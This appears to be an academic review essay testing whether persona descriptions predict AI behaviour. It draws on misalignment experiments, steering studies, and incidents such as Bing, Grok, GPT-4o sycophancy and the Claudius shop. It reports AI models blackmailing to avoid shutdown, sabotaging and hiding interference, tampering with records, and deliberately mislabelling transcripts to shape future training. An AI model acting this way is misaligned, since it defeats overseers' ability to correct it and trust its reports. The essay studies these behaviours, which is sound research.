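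A reply to a grieving user differs in content from a reply about code, so the axis may partly measure the topic. It also seems to measure something about conduct, because a first reply's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. The users were all simulated, and none of the three models was at the frontier.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found drift in coding sessions. At 12 points in a real session of 1,242 turns, they asked 23 models unrelated personal questions, such as which programming language they liked best. A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no preferences might answer "Python" during the session. Compared with meaningless filler of the same length, the session lowered 17 models' scores for Assistant-like manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often present at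 the earliest point tested and did not build up gradually. A short reminder usually reversed it, although control tests suggest that the interruption mattered more than the reminder's content.

The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured internal activity during replies about code, in much shorter conversations, while Ding and colleagues measured how models answered personal questions. Developing a favourite programming language is also a small change of character, and it gives little reason to expect the model to be less honest or helpful.

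*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports another regularity inside models. Questions about the same kind of situation produced similar activity in neurons linked to personas. The evidence is weak because it comes from a method designed to find whatever best separates groups already known to differ.

### Goal conflicts in simulated companies

The most serious failures of this kind come from tests in which a model works as an agent in a fictional company. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models from several developers tasks in which a goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Developers had trained these models to be harmless, and anyone relying on the description "harmless assistant" would not have predicted that some of them would do serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

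Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI usually go. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues predicts this, because the name is evidence about which character is acting. But the rate was still quite high when the AI was named Claude, so a different name cannot fully explain the misbehaviour.

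Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward never resort to blackmail in the original test, according to Anthropic's statements in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 this is close to accommodation, because Anthropic trained them on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The later models did not receive this training, so their results are better evidence of a general trait, though their training text may have included descriptions of the test.

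Models from mid-2026 still failed in new scenarios, and in different ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each scenario 20 times per model. When a research team overruled an agent's ethical objections to an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. When a company founder wanted to conceal a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers were looking for failures, so these figures do not measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

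GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 runs. In one similar run it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in another it warned them without telling the founder. Neither "loyal to its user" nor "law-abiding" predicts all of these actions. Another language model played the founder and could word its messages differently in each run, so the differences in GPT-5.5's behavior could be random or could depend on what the founder said.

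A simpler experiment by Lynch and colleagues does separate the two. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models *not* to behave as Sonnet had. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. In another version, transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used this way instead, and Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

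Only the stated use of the labels had changed, so noise can't explain the difference. "Labels transcripts accurately" is a bad description of these models, but "protects refusals that it approves of" fits both versions. The researchers had first noticed the pattern in earlier transcripts, and reversing the consequence was a new test that this description could have failed. But when the researchers defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of attempts and mostly declined to give one. Models from other companies rarely mislabelled the transcripts even under the original definition, but the researchers had chosen cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend.

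## Experiments that change training or internal activity

Most of the experiments so far changed only the text a model read. Researchers can also change the model itself, by training it further or by altering its internal activity while it writes. Persona descriptions have had some of their best results in these experiments, so any count of their failures has to include these results too.

### Training on insecure code

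In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course.

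The persona explanation starts from the fact that people who slip flaws into other people's code are more likely than most to be malicious. Training on such code should therefore make malicious versions of the Assistant more probable, as Marks and colleagues argue. In the odds form of Bayes's rule,

odds of malice after = odds before × P(flawed code | malicious) / P(flawed code | helpful)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of an assistant being malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious assistant writes flawed code 50% of the time and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each example of flawed code then multiplies the odds by ten, so three examples make them even. But if the user asks for flawed code, both kinds of assistant will provide it, so the examples don't change the odds.

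In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction before every training example and left it out when they tested the model. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. The same instruction worked on two other datasets, one of which showed only eccentric taste in art and music. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help.

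Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training data less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This mechanism doesn't require characters. In one of their experiments, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but often in capitals. Writing in capitals doesn't amount to a character, so inoculation seems to work on habits of any kind, and its success is only modest evidence for personas.

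The misalignment itself also has rival explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to the erosion of safety training. That can't fully explain it, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while holding its questionnaire answers under other personas constant. If the Assistant still turned malicious, a shift towards a worse character would be enough to explain the misalignment.

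Inoculation does not erase the behaviour either. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models with the prompt "You write insecure code", and they have no explanation for this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. Similarity in internal state predicted this better than similarity in wording, although the evidence is only correlational.

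### Explained afterwards or forecast?

The idea that language models simulate characters was in print by 2022, but emergent misalignment still surprised the people who studied it three years later. Wang and colleagues called it "surprising" in June 2025, in the same paper that offered a persona explanation, and Marks and colleagues presented their theory in February 2026 as an account of results already known. Similarly, the course-material result was a control in the original study, and Tan and colleagues later explained it, in October 2025, as a kind of inoculation.

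The 2022 idea wasn't designed to fit the insecure-code result, but it didn't entail that result either, so the result doesn't count as a prediction on White's definitions. A reader in 2022 could just as well have expected training on flawed code to produce a careless programmer, or a decent assistant with one bad habit. The calculation above favours malice only because of the figures that went into it. The persona account therefore deserves some credit for making sense of emergent misalignment, an odd result, but little for predicting it. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers first identified something inside the model and then used it to forecast behaviour.

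### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find a trait in a model's internal activity. For a trait such as sycophancy, an automated procedure writes prompts that make the model show the trait and prompts that make it do the opposite. The researchers record the network's activity during both kinds of response and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

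The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. To test it, they steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to the activity *h* while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the added vector. In two small open models, adding the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and adding the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts.

The vectors were also useful for prediction. The "evil" vector tended to be active just before the model gave an evil response. The researchers then measured how strongly samples from a large collection of real conversations activated each vector, and trained models on the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. The samples that most activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models, even after the researchers had filtered out openly sycophantic samples. This is novel success, since nobody had used those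 conversations to build the vector. However, the forecast came from a measurement inside the network, and someone who knew only that the model was "somewhat sycophantic" could not have made it.

### The toxic-persona feature

Researchers have to choose a trait before they can compute its persona vector. They don't have to do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to represent a model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction is called a *feature*, and researchers work out what it means from the texts that activate it most.

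Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on versions of GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training. They added each one to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting it from the models that had become misaligned in training suppressed their misalignment.

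The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared once the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

"Toxic persona" does not describe the whole character, though. Adding the feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more false statements. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase false statements. Models trained on different data showed different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no model's mixture matched the effect of any single feature. A forecast based on one toxic character would have got some of these details wrong.

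### Tests on other models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models and chose 126 features whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as manipulation or mockery. Only about 20% of them caused misalignment when added, but random features, tested in three of the models, had almost no effect. How much a feature rose during training did not predict whether adding it would cause misalignment.

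They also tested whether training on villainous text makes a model villainous, as the persona account seems to predict if these features come from villains in the pre-training text. The researchers selected the documents that most activated three of the features from a million web documents, and turned them into assistant replies that kept the human authors' content and tone. Training on these replies produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case a third of all answers were incoherent. Training on replies that a language model wrote afresh from the same documents produced up to 10.8%, with far less incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training has to tie the villain to the Assistant's role, which the synthetic replies may do more efficiently. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the simpler prediction had failed.

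Nadaf ran identical replies through one 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after a statement that the speaker was reckless and once after a statement that the speaker was cautious. The differences in activity gave him a small set of directions, which he stored before running the experiments so that what he was testing was fixed in advance. He then trained the model on bad advice.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
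|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same training, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No such training, with the persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

This is among the strongest evidence that something like a character trait exists inside a model and affects its behavior. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the procedure may have removed its ability to portray any bad adviser rather than a disposition to be one. When Nadaf removed the directions *after* training, misalignment fell by only about a third.

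In the same study, a prediction of the persona account failed. On that account, training on flawed code should do less harm when the code is framed as educational, but versions trained on the educational material gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on ordinary insecure code. Nadaf found the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small and did not appear in the answers.

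### Harmful models that describe themselves as harmless

If training selects a malicious character, we might expect that character to describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six versions of a model, each on a different harmful dataset, and asked each version whether it was more like a clearly aligned AI system or a clearly misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of runs. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, even though the security and legal versions were among the most harmful of the six.

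A malicious character might lie about itself, but if "malicious" is compatible with both answers, the question does not test that description. Weckauff and colleagues found that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. This result is compatible with the persona selection model, which does not require a coherent character, but it counts against the simpler view that all six datasets produce the same evil character.

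### Steering the Big Five

Most persona descriptions concern ordinary traits, not extremes like villainy. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su looked for features that correspond to the Big Five traits in one 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences that began with the same situation and ended with opposite reactions. After a friend's break-up, for instance, an agreeable person offers warm support, while a disagreeable one focuses on practical matters. Because both sentences share a situation, a feature active on only one of them probably relates to the reaction.

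The agreeableness feature they selected was active on 202 of the agreeable sentences and 45 of the disagreeable ones. After another language model thoroughly reworded the pairs, the figures were 224 and 64. The neuroticism feature held up less well, and its lead shrank from 274 sentences to 151. These features hold up better under rewording than many questionnaire scores do, but the check concerns descriptions of people, so a feature could track agreeableness in a text without making the model more agreeable.

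Zhang and colleagues tested that second possibility by steering the model, adding or subtracting each feature while it advised users in a separate set of situations. Some of the options reflected a high level of the trait and others a low one. The table gives the share of valid answers that chose a high-trait option.

| Trait | Feature subtracted | No steering | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
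| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All five traits moved in the intended direction, although openness hardly moved. At least 94% of the answers remained usable. For conscientiousness, the feature did better than a persona prompt, which was meant to raise the score but lowered it slightly.

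The effects on social tasks are harder to interpret. Adding the conscientiousness feature raised accuracy on questions about ethical competence from 46% to 62%, which fits what psychologists know about conscientious people. Subtracting the agreeableness feature lowered accuracy on anger management from 52% to 29%, but adding it brought no improvement. Adding the neuroticism feature improved creative skill and social warmth, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to richer associations and more emotional language. They report no predictions made beforehand, and with so many abilities tested, it is easy to find results that fit the trait. Some tests were also tiny. The scores for organisational skill under agreeableness steering correspond to 7, 6 and 5 correct answers out of 11.

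### Fourteen matches in nineteen comparisons

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues started from predictions taken from psychology. In people, for example, openness goes with higher intelligence, and anxiety impairs concentration. They steered eight models towards high or low levels of each Big Five trait by strengthening some neurons and suppressing others, then tested the models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The models' results changed in the same direction as in people in 14 of 19 comparisons (74%).

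By contrast, when Han and colleagues used self-ratings to predict behaviour, only 52% of the significant links went in the same direction as in humans. Several differences between the two studies could account for this. Han and colleagues relied on what models said about themselves, and mostly on small differences between runs. Chen and colleagues changed the internal activity directly, so they could detect a state's effect on behaviour even if the model's questionnaire answers did not reflect that state. Han and colleagues also measured different outcomes, such as risk-taking and giving way to users, whereas a score on a mathematics benchmark does not measure whether an agreeable model gives way more easily.

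The difference may also be partly luck. If each of the 19 comparisons were a coin toss, 14 or more matches would occur about 3% of the time. But a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 49% to 91%, which includes the 52% that Han and colleagues found. Both calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful because they share models and benchmarks. The published breakdown also has errors, such as listing matches for openness on 7 of 8 benchmarks when the study used six.

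Another possible explanation is that steering a trait downwards does more damage than steering it upwards. On one reasoning benchmark, all ten kinds of steering lowered accuracy, and low extraversion lowered it the most. High levels beat low levels on average for every trait except neuroticism. If turning any trait down harms a model more than turning it up, then the predictions that open, conscientious and extraverted models will do better come true whether or not the model has a personality. Neuroticism is the most informative case because psychology predicts that the low level will do better. Low neuroticism did do better on average, but by less than two percentage points, and only 57% of the comparisons matched the prediction.

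### From causing a trait to having one

These experiments would appeal to entity realists, who believe in the unobserved things that scientists can manipulate. But steering directly shows only that a direction can cause trait-like behaviour. The same direction may not cause that behaviour in ordinary use. Similarly, making a person's arm rise by electrically stimulating a muscle doesn't explain why the person raised that arm yesterday.

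To answer it, researchers need to show that the direction is active when the model shows the trait unprompted, and that removing this activity weakens the trait. Wang and colleagues came close to this for the toxic-persona feature in their misaligned models. The evidence is thinner for ordinary traits in an ordinary chat. Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's agreeableness by subtracting a feature at its highest recorded activity. A feature's activity is normally zero or above, so subtracting that much can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Setting the feature's activity to zero would be a cleaner test.

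A feature can also track a trait without affecting it. Zhang and colleagues describe one that was active on 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, yet adding or subtracting it barely changed what the model wrote. They chose their final features partly because steering with them worked. The results therefore show that some effective features exist, but not how much of the model's usual behavior depends on them.

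Marks and colleagues raise a related problem with their own evidence. Features that a model carries over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it develops during post-training. Researchers would then find mostly carried-over features, which would make the persona selection model look better supported than it is. The search by Wang and colleagues was open to this bias because they trained their autoencoder on pre-training text. It was well suited to finding characters from books and web forums, but could easily have missed a habit that post-training had built from scratch.

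## Reports from deployed systems

Companies have released chatbots that then behaved in ways their developers had not intended. Anthropic begins its account of persona vectors with two such incidents, at Microsoft and xAI, as examples of how quickly a model's personality can change. Such incidents count as failed predictions only if someone had first used a description of the persona to predict what the model would or would not do.

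We need a forecast made beforehand because persona descriptions are loose, even though on White's definitions it doesn't matter when people learn of a fact. Once we know that a chatbot has insulted someone, we can easily decide that "friendly" ruled this out, but if it had only teased them, we could just as easily decide that "friendly" allowed it. A written forecast keeps us from interpreting the description to fit what happened. It matters less when the description leaves hardly any choice about what follows from it.

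No such forecast seems to be on record for any of the incidents below, although in some cases people had already seen evidence that would have supported a correct one.

### Bing and Grok: chatbots that copied their users' tone

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot was supposed to keep its answers "fun and factual", according to AFP (2023). Users posted screenshots in which it insisted that the year was 2022 and told someone who questioned its accuracy that they had "not been a good user". The chatbot also declared its love for users and threatened blackmail.

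Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, gave two causes for the chatbot's behavior. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to match the user's tone. Microsoft then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, which removed the conditions it had blamed without changing the model. Less than a week later, Microsoft said its internal testing would not typically have included such long chats.

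Microsoft wanted its chatbot to be "fun and factual", but nobody seems to have used that aim to predict how it would behave in long or hostile conversations. There was evidence that it did not always meet the aim. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had told them they were "irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, quotes Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as saying that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without such complaints. Parakhin later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

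Microsoft said that its tests in India had used earlier models, so the complaint was not direct evidence about the new model. Still, anyone who read it and described Sydney as belligerent would have made a fairly good persona-level prediction. The incident shows that Microsoft had the wrong description or had not tested the one it had, but not that every description would have failed.

On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had significantly improved its chatbot, Grok, and that users should notice a difference. He named no specific trait, so no behavior could have contradicted the announcement. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", a character from a video game.

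Explanations of the cause differ. NPR pointed to a weekend change to the system prompt, which instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI blamed an update late on 7 July that had brought back outdated instructions. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI removed instructions one at a time to see which mattered, and found three. These were that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". As a result, Grok repeated the extremism of earlier posts in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, deleted the old code and published the new system prompt.

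Musk gave another explanation on 12 July. After several hours of trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, he wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). Both explanations may be right, since an instruction to be offensive can only bring out material that the network has already learned.

There had been a warning in this case too, in May 2025, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. By June, it would have been sensible to say that Grok's character depends heavily on its system prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the later episode did not surprise him, because developers train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. He said this afterwards, so it does not count as a successful prediction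 either.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is consistent with both incidents, because a hostile thread is evidence for a hostile character. But Microsoft and xAI each described a simpler tendency to copy the tone of the preceding text. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message largely predicts how Assistant-like the next reply will be, which is compatible with either explanation.

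Grok's new name also persisted after the fault ended. When users asked the next version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about MechaHitler and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) records that xAI then added an instruction to the prompt for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past versions. A search engine returning the wrong page would explain the surname answer as well as a change of character would.

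### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o comes closest to a failed prediction. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful". Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But an update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

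OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes in post-training that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI altered the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

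OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update", and its tests before the launch seemed to confirm this. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. However, none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that came partly from rewarding those ratings. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them, which it later called the wrong decision.

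OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. This was a real forecast and it was wrong, although OpenAI published it only after the event. But it concerned the size of the change and was not derived from any trait. The trait words would have been of little help. Telling someone that their impulsive plan is brilliant is one way of being supportive, and OpenAI acknowledges that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. A forecaster who took "supportive" seriously might even have expected some flattery. The Model Spec was clearer, but its rules set out how a model should behave and are not predictions.

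### The shopkeeper in the blazer

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the shopkeeper Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces part of the system prompt, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it was "a digital agent" that needed people to do physical work.

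On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier, then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it offered to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as a prank, and went back to running the shop.

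Nobody fixed anything, and Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or ended it. Parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using the messaging service Slack, but Anthropic does not claim that this caused the episode.

Nobody had written down a forecast, but calling this a failed prediction relies little on hindsight. The prompt described the persona as a "digital agent" from the start, and that implies, with almost no interpretation, that it will not offer to deliver snacks in a blazer. Of all these incidents, this one counts most directly against a persona description, but that description is the one in the prompt, and the model may never have fully adopted that character.

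While running the shop, Claudius gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, agreed to stop, and started again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Neither "profit-seeking owner" nor "helpful assistant" predicts that response, since the owner would have taken the money and the assistant would have got the customer the drink. A third description, "harmless", predicted Claudius's behavior well, because it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions when employees tried hard to make it misbehave.

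A prediction that later models would be equally generous would also have been wrong. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

### Mistakes that only a human could make

Like Claudius, OpenAI's o3 made claims about having a physical life. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Chowdhury and colleagues that o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It even blamed mistakes on slips in using this nonexistent laptop, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen. Users who expected an AI model to make coding mistakes would not have expected it to explain them this way.

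According to the persona selection model, the network sometimes portrays the Assistant as a literal human because most characters in the training text are human. Marks and colleagues give a milder example: Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

The theory that the persona is simply the character the developer specified cannot explain these claims, because no developer specified a laptop or a blazer. The claims also fit awkwardly with the masked-shoggoth view. If an alien agent were wearing the Assistant as a mask, we might expect something alien to appear when the mask slipped, rather than a man in a red tie. A defender could reply that only the mask's design slipped, but then the alien agent does not help explain the claims.

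The persona selection model still deserves only modest credit. Marks and colleagues published their explanation in 2026, after both incidents, and it explains why Claudius claimed to be human but not why it did so on 31 March. Models also make mistakes that no human would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that the equation was true, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a chemist who is wrong about it too. That may be correct, but it makes the theory even harder to refute.

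### Goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and it kept appearing in metaphors unrelated to folklore. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful and wise mentor enthusiastic about science.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 mentioned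 goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

Someone told that a persona was playful might have predicted odd metaphors, but not goblins in particular, and nobody seems to have predicted either. More interestingly, OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion without it. The inoculation experiments of Tan and colleagues might have suggested otherwise, since a prompt that explained the training answers kept the behaviour from spreading. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language but did not mention creatures, so perhaps it explained too little. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's own answers as training material also spread the habit. Either way,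 the network as a whole picked up a habit that began with one persona, and nobody could have predicted this from a description of the default Assistant.

### From single incidents to rates

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a kind of failure occurs. The Claudius incident, for example, showed that a model can claim to have a body even when its prompt calls it a digital agent. But most of these accounts can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because they do not say how many conversations went normally, and people rarely report a chatbot for behaving as expected. Microsoft disclosed that only about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages, but not how many of those turned hostile. Even a rare failure can produce a steady supply of screenshots. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure that affected one user in 100,000 would have reached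 5,000 people every week.

Laboratory tests do not necessarily fill this gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that most safety evaluations cover too few situations, do not represent ordinary use and are recognisable as tests. Before a new model is released, they have it write the replies in past conversations with users and count the undesired ones. This produces advance forecasts, which were missing from all the incidents above. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

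Predicting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI also used WildChat, a public collection of conversations, to forecast failures whose rates varied by a factor of 10,000. These forecasts were imprecise, but far more informative about rates than anecdotes. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a failure forecast at one conversation in 10,000 might occur in one in 1,000.

None of these forecasts uses a description of the model's character. They rely on sampling from the model instead, so they provide a baseline that a persona description has to beat. Someone who thinks "supportive" or "honest" is the best guide to a new model's conduct could write down, before its release, which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common, and compare the result with that 92%.

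## How well traits predict behaviour in humans

Many studies of language models use people as the standard of comparison. Han and colleagues, for example, tested whether traits relate to behaviour in models as they do in people, and found that the direction of the relationship matched only slightly more often than chance. But human traits also predict single acts poorly. Psychologists argued about this for decades, and their responses to the problem show what evidence a defender of persona traits would need.

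### Mischel's challenge

In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on traits and behaviour. The correlation between people's scores on a trait and what they did in a particular situation rarely exceeded about 0.3. To get a sense of this figure, pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher score will show more of the behaviour. If scores and behaviour are jointly normal (both follow bell curves), the chance of winning is

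P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.3 this is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

People's behaviour in one situation also poorly predicted their behaviour in another. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Newcomb kept daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. He was shocked to find that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

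Most of us expect people to behave far more consistently than they do. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) cites a study in which people estimated how often the more honest of two individuals in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. They typically said about 80% of the time, which would require a correlation of about 0.81 between situations. The measured correlation was 0.23, which implies less than 60%. So when a language model's persona shows a trait in one test but not in another, we may be surprised partly because we expect more consistency than people show.

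Mischel argued in his book that broad traits are too crude to capture how finely people distinguish between situations. Many psychologists misread this as an attack on the whole idea of personality. A state licensing exam asked which psychologist did not believe in personality, and the correct answer was Mischel.

### From inconsistent conduct to a lack of character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used this research against theories of ethics that rely on virtues such as compassion. One of Doris's examples is a 1972 experiment in which researchers left a dime in the coin slot of a public telephone for some callers. An assistant then dropped a folder of papers in each caller's path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*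 (2016) notes that this study had replication problems, but that many other studies found a similar effect of mood on helping.

The encyclopedia reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices, suitable experiments would show most people behaving in a certain way.
2. The experiments do not show this.
3. So most people do not have the traditional virtues or vices.

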